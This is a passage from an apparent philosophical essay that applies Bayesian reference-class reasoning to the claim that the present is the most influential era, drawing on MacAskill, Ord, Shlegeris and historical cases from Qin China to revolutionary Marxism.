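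All of this took t to be zero. If one of the ten alarms was true, the prior doubles to 2/102, the Bayes factor rises slightly to 11, and the posterior is 18%. If five were true, it is 54%. So once we take the prior from the list, the answer depends mainly on how many of the earlier alarms were true. (With the prior fixed at 1 in 100,000, five true alarms only raise the factor from 10 to 19, and the posterior remains tiny.)

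### Which alarms were true?

At most one era can be the most influential ever. If people in ten different eras say that theirs is the one, at least nine of them are wrong, however good their judgement. Similarly, if fans called each new holder of the women's 100-metre world record the fastest woman who will ever live, nearly all these claims would be false, even though the fans would be right that each sprinter was the fastest so far.

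The same may be true of eras. If influence has risen steadily, people in every century could have said correctly that nobody before them had been so influential. Those who added that nobody after them would be as influential were all wrong. A sceptic can fairly count these mistakes as false alarms, because they show how often such a claim seems true when it isn't. But they don't show that people reasoned badly, which is what MacAskill needs when he cites our poor record of judging historical importance as a reason to distrust ourselves.

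His example of Li Si, the adviser who spoke of one moment in 10,000 ages, is hard to score for this reason. Li Si urged the king of Qin to act quickly, warning that the rival lords would otherwise recover and form an alliance, after which no one could conquer them. Qin conquered them in 221 BC. The dynasty collapsed within about fifteen years, but the ideal of a unified China has lasted for more than two thousand. Li Si was probably wrong if he meant that no other moment would ever matter as much, but arguably right if he meant that the king had a rare chance to decide how China would be governed for a very long time.

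Even a perfect observer would have to wait to judge some eras. The philosopher Arthur Danto imagined a chronicler who writes down everything as it happens, including what goes on in other people's minds. In 1618 this chronicler couldn't have written that the Thirty Years' War had begun, because nobody knew how long it would last. Similarly, we may have to wait millions of years to find out whether "The most influential era began in 1945" is true, because a more influential era could still come along.

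Northcott (2026), in *What did Danto show?*, argues that Danto established no significant difference between historical knowledge and the knowledge that other sciences give us, although many philosophers think Danto found something peculiar to history. Northcott's view seems right here. A seismologist can't know for certain that a tremor is a foreshock until the main earthquake comes, but she can still estimate how likely it is to be one. We can likewise treat t as an unknown number about which we have some evidence, but we can't set it to zero and treat that as an observation.

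We could shorten the wait by asking a narrower question. MacAskill's restricted hypothesis compares us only with people who will live over the next 1,000 years. We could already answer the same question about the seventh century, because the thousand years after it are over. A historian could compare the influence of people in early Islam with that of people in every century up to 1700. More than one past era could pass this test, because each is compared with a different thousand years. The narrower question is also closer to what a donor needs to know when deciding whether to spend or save. The verdict on any era after about 1025 would still be open, and estimating what a unit of resources could do in the seventh century would involve a lot of guesswork, but it would be guesswork about the past, for which we have evidence.

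### A test with diplomatic cables

For smaller events, *Predicting history*, by Risi, Sharma and colleagues, compares judgements made at the time with later ones. It uses diplomatic cables, each scored by how important it seemed when it was sent. Scientific American reports that the scores were based on details such as how urgent or secret officials had rated the cable. The researchers then checked which cables appeared in a compendium that historians compiled later. Cables with the highest scores were only four percentage points more likely to appear there than those with the lowest. The most common mistakes were false alarms, in which a cable seemed important at the time but later turned out not to be.

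BusinessLIVE's *Does only hindsight ultimately decide if events are historic?* (2019) concludes that the writers of the cables did only slightly better than chance. For example, they recognised the importance of the Iranian Revolution, Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia and El Salvador's civil war at the time, but the historians left out many of the cables that had scored highly.

A difference of four percentage points may be stronger evidence than it sounds. If historians included 1% of the lowest-scoring cables and 5% of the highest-scoring ones, a high score would multiply the odds of inclusion by about five, which is quite good evidence. If the figures were 50% and 54%, a high score would hardly change the odds. The truth is probably closer to the first case, because a compendium has room for only a small share of the cables. Most high-scoring cables therefore have to be left out, even if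 officials judge well.

Risi and colleagues conclude that claims that an event is historic are likely to be spurious when made while it is happening. They also say that many events later regarded as historic attract little attention at the time. If eras are like events in this respect, people often miss a pivotal one, so assuming that a pivotal era always raises an alarm favours the hinge hypothesis too much.

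The study had a later judgement to check against, which nobody has for whole eras, but that judgement came from particular historians. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The evolution of successful prediction* (2019), the researchers write that historical significance is specific to observers, who have their own interests and priorities, and that there may be many histories. A historian of religion and a historian of technology could get different values of t from the same ten alarms. The idea of a pivotal era is meant to avoid this, since whether decisions could settle the long-run future doesn't depend on anyone's interests. But anyone who chooses a value for t today has to rely on historians, who mostly study other kinds of importance.

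### Eras that nobody survived to count

An era that ended in human extinction would be the clearest case of a true alarm, but nobody would be left to list it. If 1,000 planets each went through ten dangerous centuries, with a 20% chance of extinction in each century, about 107 planets would survive. Historians on each surviving planet would look back on ten alarms and no extinctions. If they used the rule of succession, they would put the risk in the next dangerous century at 1 in 12, or about 8%, when it is really 20%. If the risk had been only 1% per century, about 904 planets would have survived, and their historians would have had the same record and reached the same estimate of 8%.

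Survival can still be some evidence of safety. Suppose there are 1,000 planets of each kind. About 1,011 survive in all, and 89% of these are the safer kind. A historian who regards herself as a random survivor should therefore think her planet is probably one of the safer ones. But philosophers disagree about whether people can legitimately reason about their own place in the world this way. The inference is also about the average risk, not about which of the ten alarms were justified.

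The problem mainly affects alarms about extinction. Nobody thinks that the Reformation could have killed everyone, so its place on our list doesn't depend on our luck in surviving. If we put religious upheavals and nuclear crises in one class, the survivors' record is a reasonable guide to the upheavals but a poor guide to the crises.

People can also survive a danger because they took the alarm seriously, so their survival doesn't show that the alarm was false. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended without a nuclear war, but we can't score it from that outcome alone. To decide whether the crisis *could* have settled much of the long-run future, we would have to know how likely a nuclear war was and what it would have done to humanity.

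### If "pivotal" means "transformative"

Many people who call the present pivotal mean only the weaker claim that it will change how most people live for centuries to come. By this definition, we can already score many past eras, and t is much larger. The start of the industrial revolution clearly counts, and the beginnings of Christianity and Islam very plausibly do too. Economists' lists of general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, suggest further candidates.

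Suppose that five of the ten alarms in the worked example were true in this weaker sense. The prior is then 6/102, the false-alarm rate is 5/95, and the Bayes factor is 19, which together give the posterior of 54%. Counting only the alarmed centuries gives 6/12, or 50%. If all ten alarms were true, the false-alarm rate would be zero and the formula would make it certain that the present is transformative. Ten cases are too few to justify certainty, and the rule of succession applied to the alarmed centuries gives a more sensible 11/12, or 92%.

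With this meaning, we can no longer assume that the quiet eras were all ordinary. The first farmers changed human life enormously, but they probably didn't know it. Suppose that five of the quiet centuries were also transformative. Then people noticed only half of the ten transformative centuries, and the Bayes factor drops from 19 to 9. But the prior rises to 11/102, because transformative centuries are now more common, and the posterior is still 52%. The two changes nearly cancel, as they did when we added quiet centuries earlier. If the prior were fixed, the posterior would fall by about half.

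So the same ten alarms can support a posterior of 9% or 54%, depending on what we take the alarms to be about. Each figure is reasonable for its own claim, but people can easily use it to support the other claim. A believer might say that about half of the earlier alarms were right that their times were transformative, and wrongly infer that we have an even chance of living at the hinge of history. A sceptic might say that no earlier era was the most influential ever, and wrongly infer that AI will probably change very little.

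### The size of the prior

The rule of succession is only suitable for a claim that can be true of many eras. If each of the next million centuries had a 1 in 102 chance of being pivotal, we would expect nearly 10,000 pivotal centuries. That makes sense if "pivotal" means "transformative", but only one century can be the most influential. For that claim we need a prior that takes account of how many other centuries there are, including future ones.

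MacAskill gets his prior from the self-sampling assumption, under which you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all the people in your world. Before looking at any evidence, a person in Scotland should put the chance of being among its 100 funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance that we are among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. If humanity settles even 0.1% of the stars in the galaxy, there could be a trillion trillion people to come, which would make the chance 1 in a million trillion. He compares this to the chance of dealing a royal flush three times in a row.

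With the larger of these priors, we would need a Bayes factor of about 10 million to reach a posterior of 1 in 10. No list of past eras could supply one that large, because our species has existed for only about 3,000 centuries. Even if just one of them had produced a false alarm, the Bayes factor would be about 3,000 and the posterior about 1 in 33,000. So anyone who accepts MacAskill's prior should find the hypothesis very unlikely, whichever past eras they count. It would be useful to know how firmly he holds that prior, since the two priors differ by a factor of ten billion, and *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* criticizes him for not really giving numbers for his own prior and posterior.

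His earlier prior of 1 in 100,000 contained a mistake. In 2019 he assumed that civilisation had a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting a trillion years, which gave an expected future of a million centuries. He inverted that figure to get 1 in a million, then raised it tenfold by considering only the first tenth of that time. William Kiely, in the online discussion of the post, and later Mogensen pointed out that one can't invert the average length of the future to get the prior. If the number of candidates, N, is unknown, the prior should be the average of 1/N, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of N.

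Suppose a host tosses a coin and invites either you alone or you and 999 others. Your chance of being the tallest guest is 1 in the first case and 1 in 1,000 in the second, so overall it is just over 50%. Inverting the average number of guests, about 500, would give only 0.2%. Kiely considered a similar case, a civilisation with a 1% chance of ending in each century. It lasts for 100 centuries on average, but the prior that its first century is the most influential is about 4.7%, not the 1% that inverting the average would give. Short futures contribute most to this prior because the first century has few others to compete with.

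Mogensen applies this to our own case. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, that alone gives a prior of about 1 in 77,000 that we are among the million most influential people from now on. This is at least thirteen orders of magnitude higher than 1 in a million trillion. He also considers a prior based on the past. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so the chance of being among the million most influential people so far is at most 1 in 100,000. But he thinks this prior is of little use to MacAskill, who already believes that we are more influential than anyone before us.

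MacAskill accepted the correction in the online discussion, but replied that being the most influential person in a short history is much less important than being the most influential person in a vast one. That is why his later version of the hypothesis includes the vast future, and the prior for that version really is tiny. The price is that it no longer quite fits Parfit's idea, as Mogensen objected. (Toby Ord rejects the uniform prior altogether, and would give earlier times a better chance than later ones.)

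A Bayes factor of 10 raises Kiely's prior of 4.7% to a posterior of about 33%, but this may count some evidence twice. The prior is that high because civilisation may end soon, and people judge this risk partly from the existence of nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and advanced AI. The same facts are a large part of why the present seems pivotal, so if they have already raised the prior, they should not also count in full towards the Bayes factor.

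## Counting all past generations

The widest class contains every generation that has ever lived. Its main advantage is that it makes it hard to choose eras to suit a conclusion, as a sceptic does by comparing the present with the Reformation and the world wars, which were full of alarms, or a believer does by comparing it with the quiet Stone Age. The class is also so large that one doubtful case hardly changes the frequencies.

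In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill gives another reason for counting everybody. Exactly one person will be the most influential, so we know that frequency without studying history. He adds that changing the size of the class isn't a problem. In his example, a Scot is far less likely to be the funniest person in the world than the funniest in Scotland, but these are different claims, so the probabilities don't conflict.

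But MacAskill's class also includes future people, and all we know about them is that there may be very many. We can learn how often eras have seemed pivotal, or turned out to be, only from past people. If we include all of them, we still have to decide what to count.

### Centuries, generations or people

Our species is about 300,000 years old. By a common estimate, about 100 billion people have lived in that time, of whom roughly 8 billion are alive now.

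| Unit | Number so far | Share belonging to the present |
|---|---|---|
| Centuries | 3,000 | 0.03% |
| Generations of 25 years | 12,000 | 0.008% |
| People | about 100 billion | about 8% |

The total number of people who have ever lived is partly guesswork, because nobody recorded births for most of human history. If it were 120 billion, the share alive today would be about 7%. We could also count years lived instead of lives, which gives less weight to the many people who died as small children. One commenter on the 2019 post estimates that people alive today account for between 1 in 14 and 1 in 7 of all the years humans have lived.

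Counting people shifts the reference class towards recent times. Suppose we divide the past into ten blocks of 10 billion births each. On the usual population estimates, the first block covers close to 290,000 years, nearly all the time before farming, while the last covers about 80 years.

This matters for the false-alarm rate. If people raised false alarms in 10 of the last 3,000 centuries, the rate is 1 in 300 and the Bayes factor is 300. But MacAskill's examples run from Moses to the Second World War, a stretch of time that contains well over half of all births. If the alarms fall in five of the ten blocks, the false-alarm rate is one half and the Bayes factor is only 2. With a fixed prior, switching from centuries to people therefore makes the same alarms 150 times weaker as evidence. (If the prior comes from the same list, most of the difference cancels, as it did when we added quiet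 centuries.)

In a note he later added to *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill says he now asks about the most influential people rather than the most influential times, because people are "the more natural reference class" and the question about people bears more directly on what to do. The two questions can have different answers. He suggests that the 20th century may have been a bigger deal than the 17th, but that an altruist in the 17th could still have had more direct impact because only a fifth as many people were alive.

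### Ord's prior

In the same discussion, Toby Ord objected that MacAskill's uniform prior has the wrong shape because an early extinction or lock-in rules out a later one, which is also why Shulman expected influence to fall. Suppose each century has a 10% chance of settling the future if no earlier century has done so. Then the first century has a 10% chance of being the one that settles it, the second 9% and the third 8.1%. The earlier centuries have a higher chance only because they come first.

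We don't know the real chance per century. Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and after n centuries without the event it gives the next century a chance of 1/(n+2). Ord prefers to start from the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on values close to 0 and close to 1 and gives 1/(2n+2), or about half as much. Ord took our species to be 2,000 centuries old, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000 by Laplace's rule and 1 in 4,000 with the Jeffreys prior.

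He then argued that we should measure time by a clock that ticks each time a human life ends. He estimated that 1 in 20 of all the people who had ever lived were alive in 2019, which raises the two figures to 1 in 20 and 1 in 40. With a share of 8%, they would be about 8% and 4%. MacAskill's prior was 1 in 100,000, so 1 in 40 is 2,500 times higher. The new shape accounts for a factor of 25 and the change from centuries to people for a factor of 100, so the choice of unit matters more here than the choice between two theories of priors.

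MacAskill replied that the result is very sensitive to when we start counting. He listed six possible starting points. With rough dates for five of them, and centuries as the unit, we get:

| Start of the count | Centuries so far | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial revolution | 3 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 8 |
| First civilisations | 50 | 1 in 52 | 1 in 102 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 3,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
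| Genus *Homo* | 25,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Mammals | 2 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 4 million |

Ord answered that the starting date matters much less if we count people, because populations were so small for so long. It then makes little difference whether our species is 200,000 or 300,000 years old. But someone might start the count in 1750, on the grounds that nobody before then could have destroyed humanity or locked in its values. That would exclude most of the 100 billion people, and those alive today would be a large share of the rest. The uniform prior has a similar problem, since it also needs an end date.

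MacAskill also showed that Laplace's rule gives strange results for superlatives. Suppose that only three people will ever live. The first gives herself a 1/2 chance of being the most influential. If she isn't, the second has a 1/3 chance, and if he isn't either, the third has a 1/4 chance. The probability that one of them is the most influential is then 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12, or 3/4, when it should be 1.

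Ord accepted that the rule doesn't suit superlatives in a population of known size. He would use it when we have very little idea how many people there will be, or when an early event rules out later ones. Another commenter compared the first year in which somebody was named Steve with the year with the most Steves. It is reasonable to expect the first Steve early, but the peak could come much later. Extinction and lock-in are like the first Steve, while the most influential century is more like the peak.

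As MacAskill pointed out, the two philosophers were partly giving priors for different claims. Ord's is better suited to the claim that the present is pivotal, and MacAskill's to the claim that we are the most influential people ever. But the claims are connected. Ord notes that if this turned out to be humanity's last century, nobody would be surprised to learn that it was also one of the most influential. A prior that makes it almost impossible for us to be the most influential people ever therefore makes extinction this century almost impossible too, and Ord doesn't think we can know that before looking at any evidence.

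The historical record counts against Ord's prior. If we use Laplace's rule and count in centuries, the chance that 2,000 of them would pass without the event was only 1 in 2,001. Ord conceded that this "reflects poorly on the prior", though he didn't think it ruled the prior out. His own version gives a chance of about 1 in 80. This rises to about 1 in 8 if we count people, which gives 20 past periods instead of 2,000.

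We may not want to commit to either prior. If we give Ord's figure of 1 in 40 a weight of 10% and MacAskill's 1 in 100,000 a weight of 90%, the average is about 0.25%, or 250 times MacAskill's figure, so even a small weight on Ord's figure makes a big difference. But MacAskill replied that such a long time without the event should make us favour priors on which it is rare. Suppose we chose the weights before looking at the record, and MacAskill's prior made an uneventful past almost certain. Ord's prior gave that past a 1 in 8 chance, so updating on it reduces the weight on his prior to about 1.4% and the average to about 0.035%, which is still more than 30 times MacAskill's figure.

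### The surprise of being early

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that the improbability MacAskill saw in our living at the most influential time comes mostly from our living so early. If humanity has a vast future, it is already extremely unlikely that we would be among the first 100 billion people, and nearly everyone accepts that we are. Roughly a tenth of those people are alive now, so finding ourselves in the most influential century would be only about ten times as surprising as finding ourselves this early.

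One of the people who replied to Shlegeris worked through the arithmetic. Suppose that 10^100 people will ever live. A person chosen at random has a chance of 10^-90 of being among the 10 billion most influential, and a chance of 10^-89 of being among the 100 billion earliest. For somebody who already knows that she is early, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(influential | early) = P(early | influential) × 10^-90 / 10^-89 = P(early | influential) / 10

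If a fifth of the most influential people live early, an early person has a 2% chance of being one of them. MacAskill agreed with this calculation. It shows that the size of the future can't settle the question on its own. We also have to estimate how likely the most influential people are to live early.

Early people may have more influence than later ones, because they can affect later people but not the other way round, and because they are more likely to live before any lock-in. The growth of knowledge, however, favours later people. MacAskill concluded that our earliness should enormously raise our estimate of the chance that the present is pivotal, but by less than Ord's prior implies.

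He also pointed out that if being early were enough, hunter-gatherers and medieval farmers could have done even more good than we can. He asked whether giving a bag of oats to an altruist in one of those periods would do more good than selling it today, and thought selling it was better. Someone replied that 50 kg of oats would sell for only about £6 now but would have been far more valuable to a medieval villager. That makes the comparison closer, though the villager would still need to know what to do with the oats.

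Shlegeris thought that someone who refuses to believe in extraordinary coincidences should doubt that we are early, and suspect instead that humanity's future is short, that we are living in a computer simulation of an early period, or that we are deeply confused. Another participant found this reasoning unhelpful. Neutrinos outnumber humans by more than 10^70 to one, so by the same logic we should be far more surprised to be human than to be early, yet we can assess the danger from engineered diseases without first resolving that surprise. However large a class we choose, the improbability of belonging to our part of it cancels out once we account for what we know about our situation. This seems right to me about surprise, but it doesn't affect the false-alarm rate, because we do learn something by checking how often people in other eras were wrong.

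### Is the present just another generation?

If we treat the members of a class as *exchangeable*, we assume that reordering them would not change their joint probability, and so that we know of nothing special about any of them. Cards in a shuffled pack are exchangeable until somebody turns one over. But we already know a good deal about the present, and some of it seems relevant.

MacAskill himself supplies much of the evidence against exchangeability. All humans live on one planet, which makes it easier for them to cooperate and for a single disaster to kill them all. Civilisation is small compared with what it might become, so a given sum of money is a larger share of total wealth. And the economy can't sustain its current growth rate for another 10,000 years.

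These features mostly distinguish us from people in the far future. Every past generation also lived on one planet, and earlier populations were even smaller. One commenter suggested that the most influential people may have lived when the human population had shrunk to perhaps 2,000 (scholars dispute whether this happened), because any one of them might have made the difference between survival and extinction. But the commenter added that the best thing such a person could do was probably to help hunt a bison, which she would have done whether or not she cared about the distant future.

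Of the three features, only rapid growth separates us from nearly all past generations, and its effect on our influence is uncertain. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of MacAskill's chapter mentions the argument that people who care about the distant future have *less* influence in times of rapid growth, because a fast-changing world disrupts very long projects.

MacAskill's caveat about growth, that it doesn't single out this century from the next few, also applies to the other two features. In the chapter, MacAskill says that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, which is a much weaker claim than that they are alive now. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the peak falls within the next 3,000 years, and that each of those 30 centuries is equally likely to contain it. The chance for this century is then 1%. That is vastly higher than a prior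 based on everyone who might ever live, and it is the top of the range that MacAskill gave in 2019. The calculation replaces the class of all generations with a class of 30 centuries, nearly all of them in the future, so the historical record has little bearing on it.

Shlegeris argues that if centuries are exchangeable, what we learn about our own should apply to the others. Suppose that nuclear weapons alone create a 0.1% risk of extinction per century. If every century carries the same risk, humanity has about a 37% chance of lasting another 1,000 centuries and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. So anyone who accepts both exchangeability and the reality of today's risk should expect a fairly short future. This conflicts with the assumption of a vast future, on which the tiny prior against our being the most influential people depended.

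### Lucretius and Newton

People who reason from all past generations can also make the opposite mistake of failing to notice that their own time is unusual. A commenter on the 2019 post gave two examples. The Roman poet Lucretius, writing in the first century BC, saw that people were still refining and developing various arts, and attributed this to the world being young. Isaac Newton reasoned similarly about recent inventions. According to the commenter, both men explained away the rapid progress around them as the ordinary activity of a species that had only just begun.

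The original texts support this only in part. In the fifth book of *On the Nature of Things*, Lucretius argues that the world had a beginning. He cites improvements to ships and music, and the recent discovery of the philosophy he is teaching, as evidence that the beginning wasn't long ago. He doesn't claim that his own age was ordinary. John Conduitt, the husband of Newton's niece, wrote down a conversation in 1725 in which Newton argued that humans hadn't been on the Earth for long, because writing, ships, printing and the compass had all appeared within recorded history. Newton also thought that a comet might one day fall into the Sun and make it hot enough to burn up the Earth, and hinted that there had been earlier catastrophes. The commenter's version, in which comets routinely wipe out intelligent species, goes further than Conduitt's notes.

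Still, both men made a relevant mistake by leaving out nearly all the past generations. If humans had existed for only a few thousand years, a steady run of inventions would be expected of such a young species. But humans had existed for about 3,000 centuries, most of which produced very few inventions, so Newton's time looks much more remarkable. He died in 1727, a few decades before the industrial revolution. The widest reference class would have helped him see that his time was unusual if he had known how many generations it contained.

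The commenter concluded more generally that if progress keeps accelerating, every era can be more innovative and influential than all the eras before it, and that people in each era who insist their own time is ordinary will be wrong.

MacAskill replied that the examples show people also miss things, but that this gives no reason to trust the alarms they do raise. He added that if every generation is more influential than the last, that only supports his trend argument.

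On the first point, he is right if the prior is fixed. As the example of the first farmers showed, missed cases make today's alarm *weaker* evidence, and they help the believer only by raising a prior based on the historical record. But they also matter to people who see nothing special about their own time. If nobody ever missed a pivotal era, the absence of an alarm would prove that an era was ordinary. If people miss half of all pivotal eras and raise an alarm in 10% of ordinary ones, the absence of an alarm lowers the odds that an era is pivotal by only a little under half.

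## Counting only eras that believed themselves pivotal

A narrower reference class includes only eras whose people believed they were living at a pivotal time. This excludes most past generations, which left no trace of what they thought about their own time. We can't directly observe whether the present is pivotal, but we can observe that many people think it is. It therefore seems sensible to compare ourselves with earlier people who thought the same, just as Alice's insurer might compare her with other heart patients.

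Sceptics often have this class in mind. *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* quotes the essayist Freddie deBoer criticising the historian Yuval Noah Harari for believing that he lives in the most important period in human history. DeBoer says that basic psychology gives people every reason to overestimate the importance of their own time. If so, the belief reflects people's psychology more than the importance of their time, and the obvious check is whether earlier people who held it were right.

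A bias that comes from basic psychology should show up in every period, so deBoer's claim implies that people in most eras thought their own era was pivotal. If they did, this class is nearly the same as the class of all eras, and we can't use the belief to identify which eras really are pivotal. If people in only a few eras believed this, we have to judge the present from a handful of cases.

### Did most eras think this way?

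In the discussion of MacAskill's 2019 post, Philip Trammell, an economist who studies when philanthropists should spend their money, thought that for most of history people probably saw themselves as part of a stagnant or cyclical process that nobody could really change, and that they were right. He admitted that he had no quotations or statistics to support this, and said he would love to know what proportion of people before about 1500 thought they lived at a special time.

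Carl Shulman answered that millenarian cults had often existed in significant numbers. (Millenarians expect a sudden and total transformation of the world. In Christianity, this is usually a thousand-year reign of Christ.) But he agreed that the idea of systematic progress was new, and pointed out that it arrived together with actual progress.

Some historians describe premodern time much as Trammell does. According to an essay on History News Network, a site where historians write for the public, people who think time moves in cycles also think human nature is fixed, so nothing new can ever settle the argument between democracy and aristocracy. Such people have little reason to think their own generation will decide anything for good.

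*The Idea of Progress*, a Texas Tech University teaching unit, finds ideas of improvement and change in premodern writers, though nothing like the German idealists' vision of progress. The first books of the Bible and the early Greek poets describe people becoming more skilled, but place the best time, morally and in some ways materially, at the beginning. Someone who believed this could think his own age exceptionally bad without thinking that anyone's choices could settle the future.

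The German historian Reinhart Koselleck argued that Europeans began to think differently about time between about 1500 and 1800. One of his examples is Albrecht Altdorfer's painting of the Battle of Issus, which Alexander the Great won in 333 BC. Altdorfer painted it in 1529 and made most of the Persians look like the Turks who were besieging Vienna that year. He wrote the numbers of soldiers and dead on the banners but left out the date. Koselleck thought the eighteen centuries since the battle hardly mattered to Altdorfer.

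Rey's *Reflections on the Characterization of the Medieval Period in Reinhart Koselleck’s Work* (2024) compares Koselleck's account with criticism from medievalists and argues that theories of modernity should revisit their picture of the Middle Ages. This matters here because a historian who defines modern people by their openness to the future may too easily conclude that earlier people lacked it.

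Medieval Christians expected the world to end, so they certainly didn't think time was cyclical, but they could expect an end without thinking it was near. On Koselleck's account, the Church kept the end always possible and always postponed, and punished people who announced it without permission. Scholars also put the date well after their own lifetimes. In the fifteenth century, Nicholas of Cusa at one time placed the end in the early 1700s. In the sixteenth, Jean Bodin thought it quite possible that the world would last for a cycle of 50,000 years.

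Even in the recent past, people haven't always thought they were living at a turning point, and some have thought nearly the opposite. In 1992 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that nobody could improve on the ideal of liberal democracy. The historian François Hartog later argued that the West had lost its orientation towards the future and become absorbed in the present. Simon, in *History in Times of Unprecedented Change*, rejects both diagnoses, but notes that they share the conviction that no more large-scale historical change will come.

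Trammell is probably right that most people before 1500 didn't think their own time pivotal, though "stagnant or cyclical" is a poor description of Christian Europe. Shulman is right that minorities often did. Nobody has supplied the proportion Trammell asked for, and nobody can for most of the people who have ever lived, because they couldn't write. Still, the popular claim that every era thinks itself special looks false. That is also a problem for deBoer's explanation, because if the bias is always there but the belief comes and goes, something else must help produce the belief. One candidate is that the world really is changing fast.

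### Six cases

The evidence for Li Si's advice to the king of Qin comes from Sima Qian, a historian who wrote more than a century later. Li Si was talking about a dynasty's chance to conquer its rivals. After the conquest, the king made a much bigger claim. He called himself the First Emperor and decreed that his successors would be the Second, the Third and so on for ten thousand generations, though only one successor ever took a number. The most powerful man in East Asia was claiming to have settled the long-run future, but we don't know how many of his subjects believed him.

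Many early Christians expected Christ to return within their lifetimes. Paul, writing to the Thessalonians in about AD 50, counted himself among those who might still be alive, and the Gospel of Mark has Jesus say that his own generation will see the events he foretells. (Some theologians read these passages differently.) These Christians believed, on the basis of revelation, that God would end the present age and that people could only prepare for it. By the end of the first century there were perhaps 10,000 of them in an empire of about 60 million people. The end didn't come, but within four centuries Christianity was the official religion of the empire, so the first Christians did live at a very consequential time, though not for the reason they gave.

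The best-documented case of widespread belief is England in the middle of the seventeenth century. English Protestants had at first rejected millennial belief. In 1534 Anabaptists, radical Protestants who baptised adults, took over the German city of Münster, proclaimed it the New Jerusalem and introduced common property and polygamy. The local bishop's army retook it the next year. Crome (2021), in *Seventeenth-Century English Millennialism*, says that mainstream Protestants associated millennial belief with this episode, and that the Church of England dismissed it in its articles of 1553 as a fable of heretics.

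Scholars then made millenarian belief respectable. Thomas Brightman argued in a 1609 commentary that a second millennium had begun in about 1300 and that the world was gradually becoming Christian. Joseph Mede, a moderate Cambridge scholar who was not a puritan, matched up the prophecies in Revelation to produce what Crome calls a mathematically exact breakdown of history.

When civil war began in 1642, these ideas spread to people with power. Parliament had several of the commentaries printed. The assembly of clergy redesigning the English church told preachers to pray for the fall of Antichrist and the hastening of the second coming. In 1650 the English army invading Scotland declared that the monarchy of Charles I had been one of the ten horns of the Beast. Oliver Cromwell, opening a new national assembly in July 1653, told its members they were "at the edge of the Promises and Prophesies".

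It is harder to say how many people agreed with him. *Friends, take heed of setting up that which God will throw down* describes a population bombarded with supposed evidence of the coming kingdom, including biblical scholarship, eclipses and a rumour that a girl in Nottingham had come back from the dead to warn of destruction. But only 12 of the 140 members of Cromwell's assembly, or about 9%, were recognised Fifth Monarchists, though Crome adds that other members sympathised with them. The Fifth Monarchists were the group most committed to the belief that Christ's kingdom was about to replace all earthly ones.

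Some of these people thought they had to act. The preacher John Tillinghast wanted England to lead a crusade against Rome, and the Diggers began planting common land in Surrey because they thought ending private property would fulfil the prophecies. Most of them presumably also thought God had already decided the outcome, so their beliefs only partly match the definition of a pivotal era. The moderates in the assembly voted to dissolve it after five months, and the monarchy returned in 1660.

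John Adams, later the second American president, claimed that his own era was pivotal. He wrote in 1787 that the institutions Americans were then making "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years". It was therefore vital to begin well, because if Americans started on the wrong path, they would never get back to the right one except by accident. He based his argument on history rather than prophecy. The remark comes from a book in which he surveyed dozens of ancient and modern republics to find out why they had lasted or failed, so he was himself arguing from a reference class. Other leading Americans held similar views, including Alexander Hamilton, who wrote in the same year that a wrong choice about the new federal constitution would be a misfortune for all mankind.

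MacAskill suggested in 2019 that some of the American founders might be an exception to his rule that people at earlier turning points knew too little to take advantage of them. The federal constitution is still in force, but fewer than 240 of the thousands of years Adams predicted have passed. Adams was too pessimistic about whether a country that started on a wrong path could correct itself. The constitution protected slavery, and the country abolished it, though only after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people.

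William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher from New York State, predicted that the world would end in 1843 or 1844. He read the 2,300 days before the cleansing of the sanctuary in the Book of Daniel as years and counted from 457 BC, which leads to either year depending on how one handles the missing year zero. After an earlier deadline passed, many of his followers settled on 22 October 1844. Common estimates of the number of Millerites run from 50,000 to 100,000, about 0.25% to 0.5% of Americans. When nothing happened on the day, most of them gave up, but a small group reinterpreted the prophecy and went on to found the Seventh-day Adventist Church. The Millerites are a poor example of belief in a pivotal era because they didn't think anybody's decision could change whether the world would end.

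Revolutionary Marxists are a much better example. Karl Marx wrote in 1859 that the prehistory of human society would close with capitalism, which would make the transition to the next stage the most important event so far. He based this on a theory of how economies develop, which he supported with a good deal of measured evidence, including the reports of British factory inspectors. Decisions may not matter much if the outcome is inevitable, but Marxists acted as if they did. In September 1917 Lenin told his party that history would not forgive it for failing to take power at once. By the early 1980s, governments that professed Marxism ruled about a third of the world's people, though we can't tell how many believed it. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and capitalism has not given way to the society that Marx predicted.

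| Case | Main grounds | Did they think human choices would settle the long-run future? | Who shared the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin, third century BC | Military and political advantage | Li Si no, the First Emperor yes | The ruler, perhaps the court |
| Early Christians | Revelation | No | A tiny minority |
| English millenarians, 1640s and 1650s | Revelation, with calculation | Partly | Some leaders, and many others to some degree |
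| Adams and other American founders | History of earlier republics | Yes | Part of an elite |
| Millerites, 1844 | Revelation, with calculation | No | Under 1% of Americans |
| Revolutionary Marxists | Economic theory and data | Yes, with some tension | Parties, later whole governments |

### Whose belief, and on what grounds

To call an era "self-declared pivotal", we have to decide how many of its people must have thought so. Suppose that in each century from the first to the twentieth, some sect in the Christian world announced that the decisive moment had come. If one sect is enough, all twenty centuries count. If leading figures must have believed it, the much shorter list might contain the sixteenth century, when Martin Luther often expected the end within a year or so, the seventeenth, the eighteenth with its two revolutions, and the twentieth. If most informed people must have believed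 it, perhaps only the twentieth century qualifies, after the invention of nuclear weapons.

Every era in this class believed itself pivotal, so today's alarm is not further evidence that the present is pivotal. If all *k* earlier claims were false, as a sceptic would say, then by the rule of succession the probability that the present is pivotal is 1/(*k* + 2).

| Who must have believed it | Past centuries that count | Estimate for the present |
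|---|---|---|
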